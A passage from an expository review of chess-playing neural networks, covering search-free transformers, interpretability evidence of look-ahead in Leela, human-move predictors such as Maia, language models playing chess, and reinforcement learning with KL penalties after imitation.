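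Ruoss and colleagues do not know whether more scale would close the remaining gap to Stockfish. The architecture may be part of the problem. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) object in *Chessformer* that the ChessBench networks read a two-dimensional board as a line of 77 characters. They say that the position encoding weakens the connection between opposite corners, although a bishop can move between them along the diagonal. This assumes that the encoding weakens connections between squares that are far apart on the line. The ChessBench paper reports learned encodings, which need not do this, so the specific complaint may not apply.

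Chessformer gives each square its own place in the network and adjusts the connections between squares to suit the position on the board. Adding this design to Leela raised the full engine's strength by over 100 points. Leela Chess Zero's earlier *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) compared Leela's networks with DeepMind's on 1,000 Lichess puzzles, following DeepMind's method. The strongest Leela networks did better.

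### Won games and repeated positions

In one game, the smallest network could force checkmate in three moves with one knight check or in five with another, and it played the slower one. Both moves had a label of 100%, so its training did not favour the faster win.

On the next turn the program compares all the moves again, with no record of its earlier plan. When several moves have equal labels, its choice depends on small prediction errors, so it may abandon one winning plan for another. This can continue for many moves, and each move adds a small risk of a serious mistake, so the program sometimes draws or loses a game it had practically won.

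More accurate predictions would not solve this, because without a discount the labels are equal for a move that only keeps the win available and one that brings it closer. A player can therefore always choose a move with the highest value and never win. A greedy choice based on exact optimal values is safe when later rewards are discounted or when every policy eventually finishes the task successfully. With a discount of 0.99 per move, checkmate on the third move would be worth 98% of an immediate checkmate and checkmate on the fifth 96%, so the faster plan would score higher.

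The problem also occurs without a forced checkmate. The highest of the 128 bins begins at 99.2%, or an advantage of about 13 pawns, so larger advantages get nearly the same label.

Ruoss and colleagues added a rule for positions where several moves win. When the network gives each of its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning, the program checks the scores with Stockfish. If Stockfish's scores confirm this, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish ranks highest. The rule supplies the preference between winning moves that the network lacks, but it relies on a search engine. "Without search" therefore describes the network and most of its moves, but not the whole program.

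The other failure occurs because the network's input omits the game's history. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network receives only the current board and a few details such as castling rights. Two games can reach the same board through different sequences of moves, and a move may win in one and allow a draw in the other. The network has to give that move the same value in both. This input is therefore not a complete state in the sense of a Markov decision process, and more training on it cannot supply the missing history.

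To repair this, the program keeps track of earlier positions and gives a win percentage of 50% to any move that would cause a third repetition. If a repeating move is predicted at 97% and the best alternative at 90%, the program now plays the alternative. If the best alternative were only at 20%, it would take the draw. The rule recognises only immediate draws, so it cannot help the program avoid a position from which the opponent can force one several moves later.

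### Looking ahead inside the network

A program can play without search in the usual sense and still contain a network that evaluates future moves internally. More layers allow more successive steps of calculation, and ChessBench gives a hint that this helped. Among networks with the same number of parameters, one with 4 layers solved 40.5% of the puzzles, one with 8 solved 79.5% and one with 16 solved 81.3%. But the 2-layer network did better than the 4-layer one, and the 32-layer network did no better than the 8-layer one, so these scores alone are weak evidence of how the networks work.

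Leela provides more direct evidence. During training, its full engine plays against itself using *Monte Carlo tree search*, which repeatedly extends promising lines of play. The policy network then learns to predict the share of the search's visits that each move received. It is therefore also a predictor trained to copy a search, although the search uses an earlier version of the same network.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a Leela network with 109 million parameters in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network stores a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares and updates them in 15 successive layers. *Attention heads* in each layer pass information between squares. In one of their examples, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead,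 information about h4 should influence its decision to move the knight to g6.

They tested this with *activation patching*. First they made a small change to the board that spoiled the solution but hardly affected the choices of a much weaker network. Then they ran Leela on the original board, replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the probability of the correct move fell, that square held information the network needed.

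Patching the destination square of the player's second move, h4 in the example, in a middle layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to 37%.

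One attention head often carried information from the second move's destination back to the first move's. Setting this connection to zero, which changed only one of about 1.5 million attention values, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads followed the movement of particular pieces. When Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads that could trace what the moved piece would do from its future square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles.

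A *probe*, a simple model trained to read the network's activations, correctly predicted where the second move would land 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. A probe can find information that the network never uses, but the patching experiments show that the choice of move depends on information stored at these squares.

Jenner and colleagues chose atypical positions for their puzzles. From 900,000 candidates, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved, that the weaker network did not, and in which the opponent's reply was fairly predictable. In 83% of these, the opponent replied on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The experiments also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they show that Leela looks ahead in some positions, but not that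 it searches by comparing alternatives.

Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered more than one sequence of moves, but its look-ahead varied greatly with the position.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined how a newer Leela network handles alternative first moves. They trained simpler components to approximate each layer with a small number of active *features*, such as "an enemy rook protects this square", so that they could remove a feature and see which moves became less likely. They listed the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves in a position. On average, 7.05% of all the features on either list appeared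 on both, which is about 13 of the 100 on each list. The overlap was only 1.63% when the network strongly favoured one move.

These largely separate pathways suggest that the network evaluates several moves in parallel, but they do not show that it imagines a reply to each move and compares the resulting positions, as a search would. Some of the separation comes from the network's design, because it calculates each move's score from the squares where the move begins and ends. Lin and colleagues studied only one architecture, could not interpret every feature, and found that some of their tactical descriptions matched the feature's activity only about 70% of the time.

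None of these experiments used a ChessBench network. Jenner and colleagues think one may have learned something similar, because its architecture and strength resemble those of the Leela network they studied.

### Winning moves lost in the last layers

A network may compute a winning move and still play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this by reading a move from each layer of the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had used. They took the activations after a given layer, cancelled the later layers' contributions, and applied the usual policy output. The resulting players' ratings rose with depth, from 609 after the first layer to 1082 after the eleventh, 1670 after the fourteenth and 2268 after the last.

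In some puzzles, however, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They collected 8,648 of them, using nearly the same filters as for the solved puzzles. They also required the full network to find the rest of the winning line when given the first move. Almost half ended in checkmate.

Repeating the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles showed that the look-ahead was still present, with similar patterns and somewhat smaller effects. A probe could predict the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for the puzzles the network solved. The network went wrong later, and in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles the correct move was still in first place just before the final processing step of the last layer.

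The network usually replaced a forgotten solution with a cautious move. About 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move, without a capture or a check. To test whether caution caused the errors, Sandmann and colleagues used an older version of Stockfish, which measures qualities such as king safety and threats. They calculated which change in the activations would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, then added that change shortly before the last layer.

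This *steering* recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved before, which raised its score from 88.6% to 92.4%. The experiment is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but it does not identify the mechanism behind that preference. Puzzles favour sacrifices by design, so less caution might be a disadvantage in ordinary games. The last layer, where most of the solutions disappear, improves overall play by about 600 rating points.

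Lin and colleagues found a similar result in one position with the newer network. White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, which didn't affect the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7%. When they left the pawn on the board but suppressed the feature that detected it, the probability rose to 90.6%. They traced the error to the network giving too much weight to defence. One position cannot show how common such errors are, but any search that looked one move ahead and recognised checkmate would have found the winning move.

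Such errors have two possible sources. The training target could be wrong, because a move that a search visits often may not be the best choice for a player that doesn't search. Miłosz and colleagues interpret the overridden moves this way, and see them as a reason to train the network further on game results. Alternatively, the target could be right and the network could fail to predict it.

Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, and gave it the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the target would therefore have favoured the correct move, so the errors are failures of prediction, at least in these puzzles. The network probably learned to favour cautious moves from games in which caution was usually right, and still favoured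 them in positions where caution was wrong.

In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy chose. This fits the higher puzzle score of Leela's value output in the ChessBench comparison. A program that tries each move and compares the predicted values can use information in the network that the policy output does not use.

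Sandmann and colleagues found that, with enough search, the full engine solved the forgotten puzzles, though it needed more search than it would have with the policy from the second-to-last layer. Search also greatly improves ordinary play. In the ChessBench tournament, Leela was rated 2418 when it chose moves by its value output alone and 2858 when it used 400 steps of tree search per move.

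## Language models and Maia, which predict the moves people play

A chess engine can estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, but records of human games show only the move someone played, good or bad. A predictor trained on these records learns how likely people are to play each move. It can serve, for instance, as a sparring partner that makes believable mistakes. It also allows a direct comparison with a reward maximiser, because the move people are most likely to play is often not the best one.

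### Maia

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks that each predict the moves of players at one strength. Maia uses an adapted version of the chess engine Leela's network design, but it trained on human games from Lichess instead of self-play games. Each network trained on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band. The bands ran from 1100 to 1900, and the average rating on the site was 1525. Maia plays the move it predicts is most probable, without any search.

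The usual measure for such models is *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person played. Each rating band had a test set of about 500,000 positions. The test sets excluded each side's first five moves, which players often memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

| Program | Highest accuracy | Rating of the players it matched best |
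|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 15 moves deep | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Strongest version of Leela tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on 1500-rated players | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |

Chess sites usually weaken an engine for human opponents by limiting how far ahead it searches, but a reward maximiser weakened this way evidently makes different mistakes from a weak person. Every version of Stockfish, even those with a shallow search, matched the moves of 1900-rated players best, and the strongest versions were the best predictors of players at almost every level.

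Adding ten steps of tree search also lowered Maia's accuracy at predicting people's moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, although search adds hundreds of rating points to Leela's playing strength.

An accuracy near 50% may be close to the best possible in many positions. If half the players at some level choose one move, 30% another and 20% a third, even a perfect predictor matches only half of them. *UniMaia* (2026), which steers a chess network with written prompts, also reports the average probability that a model gives to the human's move. In this example, a perfect predictor's average would be 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

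### Predicting mistakes

Suppose that 60% of players rated 1100 capture a pawn in some position and lose their queen as a result. A perfect predictor of these players gives the capture a probability of 0.6, so a program that plays the most probable move loses its queen every time. If 60% had found the right move, the program would always play it, even though 40% of the players made a mistake. Choosing the most probable move therefore copies only the mistakes that most players make, while sampling from the predicted probabilities also reproduces the less common ones.

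McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. All their models predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones, but Maia predicted blunders better than Leela did in almost every comparison.

Time pressure provides a sharper test, because people play worse when they are short of time. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two networks, only one of which received the players' remaining time and recent pace. They then sampled moves from both networks in real positions where the player had less than 5% of the starting time left.

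| Who chose the move | Blunders |
|---|---|
| The human players | 11.6% |
| Network with the clock | 11.4% |
| Network without the clock | 9.5% |
| Network with the clock, given a false reading of ample time | 9.0% |

The network that predicted moves more accurately played worse chess. The network without the clock had to average over relaxed and hurried play, so it was too weak when players had plenty of time and too strong when they were short of it. Giving the network a false clock reading on the same boards shows that the clock itself caused the difference. These results come from one full training run per network and from games on one website.

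### From Maia to Maia-3

Nine separate networks can together make the implausible prediction that players at one level find a move, slightly better players miss it, and players one level higher find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with one network that receives both players' ratings. The predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of a random sample of positions, compared with 1% for the original networks. The new network's average accuracy at predicting players' moves was 53.25%, and the best original network reached 51.39% on the same test.

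A predictor of people can need more information than a reward maximiser does. In chess, the current position is enough for choosing the best move, apart from rules such as the draw by repetition. But a player in the middle of a plan is likely to continue it, and the previous moves reveal the plan. Maia-2 receives only the current position. Tang and colleagues argued that this contains nearly everything relevant to future decisions, and that the effect of earlier moves on human choices seemed small. Monroe and colleagues, however, found that accuracy rose substantially when their network also received the seven previous positions, though going back 31 positions brought no significant further gain.

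Maia-3 uses the square-by-square design that also strengthened Leela. It was compared with earlier models on 884,049 positions from blitz games. Allie, a model from 2025, reads the list of moves as a language model would.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
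| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |

The small gain from search in Allie is consistent with the loss in Maia, because Allie's search penalises departures from the moves its network predicts people will play.

Maia-3 was trained on blitz games and the released Maia-2 on slower rapid games, so a blitz test favours Maia-3. *Matilda* (2026) compared them on rapid games, and Maia-3 still matched more of the players' moves at every rating level. Among players rated 900 to 1200, the largest Maia-3 matched 52.1% of moves and Maia-2 matched 48.7%. Among players rated 2500 to 2800, the figures were 61.2% and 52.0%.

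Two other models from 2026 use the clock as well as earlier moves. *Otter* (2026) reports 47.61% accuracy for a version given only the position and 55.23% for the full version, which also uses timing and earlier moves. Its lead over Maia-2 is less certain, because it compares its own test result with Maia-2's published one. Dziwniel and Lu tested their largest network and Maia-3 on the same positions. Their network scored 56.79% on all games, and Maia-3 scored 55.45%. The gap was smaller under Maia-3's own conditions, which exclude very fast games and moves made in time trouble, at 57.88% to 57.46%. When they replaced the clock and pace readings with those from random positions, their network lost most of its advantage in severe time trouble.

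### What a model set to a low rating still encodes

Maia-2 plays badly when a user sets it to a low rating. At that setting, it might process less information about the position, or process the same information but use it differently. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) investigated this using more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but plays the engine's best move at higher ones.

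Simple probes trained on the network's activations detected 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, with about 96% accuracy. Accuracy for a typical concept varied by only about half a percentage point between ratings. The network therefore still encodes a threat when it is set to a low rating and predicts a move that doesn't address it.

Next, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which turns the activations into moves. They trained a separate copy of the layer for each concept, with the best move as the target. On new positions, with the rating set below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. The rest of the network had not changed, so its activations must already have contained enough information to pick out most of the best moves. However, the retrained layers still had to learn how to turn that information into good moves at a low rating.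 The choice of positions also made this result more likely, because Maia-2 could already solve all of them at a high rating.

A further test amplified internal features linked to the relevant concepts, without changing the last layer. This raised the share of best moves to 42.7%, while amplifying random features gave 16.3%. Both tests suggest that a predictor of weak players can contain much of what it needs to play well, and that its training target keeps this from showing in its moves.

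### How a language model plays

Chess players record games as text, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and the internet contains many such records, so a language model can learn to continue them. To play, a program gives the model the record so far, reads a move from the continuation and plays it. After the opponent replies, the program adds both moves to the record and repeats the process. This is behaviour cloning with the written record as the state. The model receives no picture of the board or statement of the rules.

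In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model tuned to follow instructions, and users soon discovered that it played chess well. In Ruoss and colleagues' ChessBench tests, it reached a rating of 1755 against other programs on Lichess and solved 66.5% of the puzzles. Their smallest network, trained on engine values, reached a rating of 2054 and solved 88.9%.

In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) reports connecting the model to Lichess, where it made at least a few thousand moves without an illegal one. The closest it came to an illegal move was when an opponent castled with "O-O" and the model continued the text with "-O", which changed the opponent's move to "O-O-O", castling on the other side of the board. Carlini tentatively suggests that the model plays well because most games people post online are good ones, so the likely next move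 is usually a good move.

As with the ChessBench networks, memory cannot account for most of this. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games. In a sample of 100 games that the network played, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn. It still won 69.6% of its games against the weakest level of Stockfish, which he rates at about 1300.

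The network had learned to keep track of the board. A probe of its activations identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy. Karvonen then erased a piece from the network's internal board without changing the text. The share of its moves that were legal on the altered board rose from 40.5% to 92%, so the network uses this internal board to choose its moves.

### Whether the record so far changes playing strength

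A game record also contains clues about who is playing. For example, suppose half the games come from strong players, who blunder on 2% of their moves, and half from weak players, who blunder on 10%. Before the first move, a good predictor expects a blunder 6% of the time. After seeing a player blunder once, it should raise the probability that the player is weak to

P(weak | blunder) = (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.83

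and expect further blunders at a rate of 8.7%. When the model is playing, the blunder may be its own, and then one mistake makes the next more likely. This is correct for imitating people, because someone who has just blundered is more likely to be a weak player. For winning the game, it is purely a disadvantage.

The simplest clue is a rating stated in the text. Carlini told GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct that the players were Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2900 and 2800. He remarked that this mattered little but did not test it, so his experiments do not show how far a text predictor responds to stated ratings. Maia-2 does respond to ratings, but it always received them as a separate input during training.

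Carlini tested the effect of earlier moves. He took puzzle positions from real games and used a program to find a different legal sequence that led to the same board, however absurd the moves. In one sequence, a player gives away the queen. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct solved only about half as many puzzles after the absurd sequences as after the real ones. Carlini suggested that the model might have inferred that the players were weak, or that the strange moves might have disrupted its internal representation of the board.

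Karvonen's experiments support the first explanation, at least for his network. A probe on the network's activations classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% when the network was untrained. He also computed a *skill vector*, the difference between the network's average activations in 2,000 games by strong players and in 2,000 by weak ones. Adding this vector to the activations should make the network predict the moves of stronger players.

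| Start of the game | Wins normally | Wins with skill vector added | Wins with skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual starting position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Random moves can leave one side with a lost position, but they should harm the opponent about as often as the network, so the drop in the network's win rate from 69.6% to 16.7% must have another cause. Adding the skill vector recovered half of the drop, but raised the win rate by less than 3 points in games with the usual start. It helped most when the earlier moves looked like those of weak players, as expected if the network had lowered its estimate of the players' skill. The rest of the drop may come from unfamiliar positions, or the vector may only partly correct the estimate.

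### How a predictor can outplay its sources

A model that predicts weak players perfectly cannot play better than the best of them if it samples its moves from its predictions. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a simple case in which several players face the same positions and contribute equally to the data. The ideal predictor gives each move its average probability across the players, so its expected reward is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best player's.

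The result changes if the program favours the more probable moves. This is usually done with a *temperature* τ, which replaces each probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/τ). With τ = 0.5, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. As τ approaches 0, the program always plays the most probable move, which amounts to a vote among the players.

Suppose that every position offers one right move and one tempting mistake. Each of three players finds the right move in 70% of positions, and their mistakes are independent. At least two of them are right with probability

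0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The predictor has learned how often the players choose each move, so playing the more probable move is right in 78.4% of positions. This is more often than any of the three players is right, and the predictor was trained without any reward.

Voting does not help in every case:

- If all three players make the same mistakes, the vote is right in 70% of positions, like each of them.
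- If the players are right in 90%, 60% and 60% of positions, the vote is right in 79.2%. It beats the two weaker players, but they sometimes outvote the best one.
- If each player is right in only 40% of positions, the vote is right in 35.2%, because the tempting mistake usually wins.

A single player can also be enough if the mistakes are random. A player who finds the best move 60% of the time, and otherwise picks evenly among four others, plays each of those only 10% of the time, so the most probable move is always the best one.

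Different areas of expertise combine in the same way. Suppose one player knows every opening, another knows every endgame, and each chooses at random among five moves elsewhere. If openings and endgames are equally common, each player is right 60% of the time. But averaged over the two players, the right move in every position has a probability of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.6 and each other move has a probability of 0.1, so the most probable move is always right.

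To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three language models, called ChessFormer (unrelated to the design of Maia-3), on Lichess games. Each model saw only games by players rated up to a limit, which was 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. At a temperature near 0, the first two played at around 1500, well above anyone in their data. At the normal temperature, they played no better than the players they were trained on. For the model with the 1000 limit, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that Stockfish ranked best from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its chances of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

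The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, because moves in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits. If better players make fewer individual mistakes and share more of the remaining ones, voting can remove fewer errors. Three datasets are weak evidence for this, though, and the same pattern might appear if a network of this size can learn only so much from text.

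Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find ideas beyond any human expert. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can surpass its sources, which they call skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. The vote among three players is an example of denoising, and the pair of specialists is close to selection. Only generalization would need more than choosing well among moves the players already make.

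### Tests that tell a predictor from a reward maximiser

A predictor that always plays the most probable move can win many games, so its results alone may not distinguish it from a weak reward maximiser, but the following tests can.

| Behaviour of the predictor | Test | What a reward maximiser would do |
|---|---|---|
| Copies weak play | Begin with an opening that people usually answer badly | Play the strongest reply it can find |
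| Responds to style | Reach one position by sensible moves and by absurd ones | Play equally well both times |
| Makes illegal moves | Begin with random moves and do not filter the output | Choose only among legal moves, if it has the rules |
| Has no preference of its own for winning sooner | Offer both an immediate checkmate and a slower forced win | Take the quicker win, if later rewards count for less |

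Carlini ran the first test with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king on the second turn. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct replied by moving its own king, which is one of the worst replies, instead of sensibly developing its pieces. People who play the Bongcloud are rarely serious, and their opponents often join in, so this was probably an accurate prediction.

His puzzles with two histories test for style. A reward maximiser might also use the opponent's record, for example to set a trap for a careless player. But it would do so to win, and a record of poor play would not make its own moves worse.

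Illegal moves are rare in ordinary games but can still matter. Karvonen's network made a legal move 99.8% of the time. If the errors are spread evenly, it has about a 92% chance of playing 40 moves without an illegal one. GPT-4 could not finish a game against Carlini without making a few illegal moves. Such errors come from the lack of a rule check rather than from prediction itself, since Maia also predicts human moves but its program can discard illegal ones before choosing.

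The test with two winning moves is the hardest to interpret. Strong players usually take an immediate checkmate, so a good predictor of strong players will too, and a reward maximiser without a discount has no reason to hurry, as with the ChessBench labels. It would help to repeat the test with some records that suggest weak players and others that suggest strong ones. A predictor should find the quick checkmate less often when the players seem weak, but a reward maximiser's choice should stay the same.

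### Text predictors after GPT-3.5

For some time, later language models did not improve on GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct at chess. Willison (2024) describes experiments by a blogger called Dynomight, who got GPT-4o, a later OpenAI chat model, to play almost as well. The two most helpful changes to the prompt were including three examples of a game record with a suitable answer, and having the model repeat the whole list of moves before adding its own. Repeating the moves may have helped the model reconstruct the position. GPT-4o could therefore play better than its first answers suggested. Willison added that no model from another company had yet shown any talent for chess, and thought the chess games in OpenAI's training data explained the difference.

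In 2026, researchers were still using GPT-3.5 as a reference for predicting human moves. In a comparison by Monroe and colleagues, it predicted them more accurately than Maia-2, even though it was trained on general text. It was less accurate than the smallest Maia-3 model, which has 1/35,000 as many parameters. Higher accuracy at predicting human moves need not mean stronger play.

A good chess result from a recent chat or reasoning model would not show what text prediction alone achieved, because developers usually train these models further, often with rewards for correct or preferred answers. Even GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had some tuning to follow instructions. The networks of Karvonen and of Zhang and colleagues are better examples of prediction alone, because they learned only to continue game records. To measure what reward adds, researchers need to compare the same network before and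 after training with reward, as Miłosz and colleagues did with a chess network that had first learned to copy a search.

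## Chess networks and language models trained on reward after prediction

Miłosz and colleagues started from the Leela project's Chessformer network, which has about 191 million parameters. It had learned to predict how often a tree search would visit each move. They then trained it on the results of games it played against itself, choosing every move without search.

They name two mismatches between copying a search and playing without one. First, the search's most visited move may not suit a player who does not search. For example, a sacrifice may work only if the player calculates every later move and so finds the follow-up. Second, a player with search produced the training games, so the network reaches different positions when it plays on its own, which is a case of distribution shift. Rewarding the network for winning its own games addresses both mismatches.

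### Learning from game results

Let v(s) be the chance of a win from position s, as the network's value output predicts it, plus half the chance of a draw. After a move, v(s′) is the opponent's score, so the mover's score is 1 − v(s′). The *advantage* of the move is

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

If the network rates its own position at 0.50 and the opponent's next position at 0.42, the advantage is 0.08 and training makes the move more likely. If it rates the opponent's position at 0.55, the advantage is −0.05 and the move becomes less likely. Training also updates the value output by bootstrapping, using the actual result at the end of each game. The method still relies on predictions, but it adjusts the policy directly instead of choosing moves greedily from the values.

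An update can credit only the moves that the network samples. If the probability of a good move falls to nearly zero, the network stops playing it and never sees its reward. To prevent this, Miłosz and colleagues added a KL penalty, which charges the network for moving its probabilities away from the original ones:

β Σ π₀(a) log(π₀(a)/π(a))

π₀ is the original policy, π is the current one and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the original network gives two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and training changes them to 0.99 and 0.01, the sum is 0.78. It grows without limit as the second move's new probability approaches zero.

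Language model training usually swaps the two policies and uses Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)). In the same example this sum is only 0.31, and it can never exceed 0.36 as long as probability shifts from the second move to the first. A model can therefore drop almost all of its options and incur only a small penalty, provided that the original policy gave the remaining one a high probability.

### What two thousand updates gained

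Each run had 2,000 updates, with one move from each of 1,024 parallel games per update. Some runs also used an *adaptive temperature*, which makes self-play less random once the value output predicts a nearly certain result. An *entropy bonus*, the standard way to maintain exploration, favours spreading probability over all legal moves. The table gives 95% intervals.

| Further training | Temperature | Puzzles solved | Rating change |
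|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.85% ± 0.15 | 0 |
| Game results, no penalty | Adaptive | 94.06% ± 0.15 | +9.8 ± 8.2 |
| Game results, entropy bonus | Adaptive | 94.90% ± 0.14 | −5.8 ± 8.3 |
| Game results, KL penalty | Adaptive | 94.87% ± 0.14 | +11.7 ± 8.3 |
| Game results, KL penalty | Fixed | 94.72% ± 0.14 | +16.6 ± 8.3 |
| Game results, reversed KL penalty | Adaptive | 94.83% ± 0.14 | +16.2 ± 8.3 |
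| Puzzle solutions only | – | 96.80% ± 0.11 | −258.0 ± 9.1 |

After training with the KL penalty and the adaptive temperature, the network solved 81.4% ± 0.5 of forced checkmates in four moves, up from 77.2% ± 0.6. The largest rating gain, 16.6 points, came from a different run with the fixed temperature. That gain corresponds to an expected score of about 52% against the original network, and in a direct match that version won 361 games, drew 318 and lost 321.

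Miłosz and colleagues caution that this result is the best of many configurations, each run once, so part of the gain may be luck. The KL penalty added about 17 points with the fixed temperature but only about 2 with the adaptive one, so the two techniques partly substitute for each other. All the results come from one game and one network.

The penalty had a clearer effect on variety. The original network spreads 95% of its probability over about 22,000 different sequences of four opening moves, two by each side. After training with the KL penalty and the adaptive temperature, the figure was about 1,400, compared with about 700 for the reversed penalty. Without any penalty, a single sequence had 99.9% of the probability. That network still solved slightly more puzzles than the original, so puzzle accuracy alone is not enough to detect this loss of variety.

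### A better puzzle solver and a weaker player

The last row of the table comes from a control experiment. Miłosz and colleagues trained the same original network for the same number of steps to predict puzzle solutions, with no games and no reward. On puzzles rated 2400 or above, it improved from 60.0% to 68.0%, a gain about three times as large as the largest from any run with reward. But in a match against the original network, it won 169 games, drew 101 and lost 730.

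They blame the mismatch in positions. Every puzzle contains a winning move, but most positions in a game do not, so a network trained only on puzzles may attempt a combination when it needs a quiet move. The control also learned from fixed answers instead of game results, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the positions from that of the training signal.

The same problem appeared in a milder form with the entropy bonus, which produced the highest puzzle score of any run with reward, but did not improve playing strength. With a much larger bonus, the network still solved 83.1% of 10,000 puzzles but lost 933 of its 1,000 games against the original.

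### Moves that reward did not recover

The network trained with the KL penalty and the adaptive temperature solved 1,405 puzzles that the original network had failed, but it failed 383 that the original had solved. To find out which errors training could correct, Miłosz and colleagues grouped all 6,840 puzzle positions in which the original network chose a wrong move by the probability it had given to the right move.

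| Original probability of the right move | Positions | Corrected by training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | 0 |
| 5% to 15% | 1,345 | About 4% |
| 15% to 30% | 2,897 | 21% to 22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | About 41% |

The figures combine the KL penalty and the reversed penalty because the two gave nearly the same results. The network had ranked the right move second in 71% of the positions, and training corrected 29% of these. It corrected none of the 186 positions in which the network had ranked the right move sixth or lower.

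The mathematics of the update helps explain this pattern. On average, without the KL penalty, an update changes the raw score behind a move's probability p in proportion to

p × (A − average A)

where the average is over the moves the network might sample. Suppose a winning move has an advantage of 0.5 and all other moves have 0. If p is 0.30, the product is 0.30 × (0.5 − 0.15) = 0.105. If p is 0.04, it is 0.04 × (0.5 − 0.02) = 0.019, less than a fifth as much, although the move is just as good. The less likely move usually also has further to climb. In the corrected positions, the network's first choice had led the right move by a median of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 24 points in the others.

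The KL penalty cannot supply a missing move either, because it protects moves in proportion to their original probability. The run was short, at 2,000 updates, so a longer one might still recover some of these moves.

Some of what training added to the policy was already present elsewhere in the network. Miłosz and colleagues examined six corrected positions, and in five of them the original value output already distinguished the winning move from the one the network played. The advantage could therefore favour the winning move as soon as self-play sampled it.

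### The best policy under a KL penalty

Language models often go through the same two stages. A model first learns to predict text, then trains on a reward for whole answers. The reward may come from a second network that predicts which of two answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as comparing the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution.

If training maximised only this reward, the best policy would give all its probability to the highest-scoring answer. A model asked for a story, for example, would write the same one every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this *distribution collapse*. It would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration.

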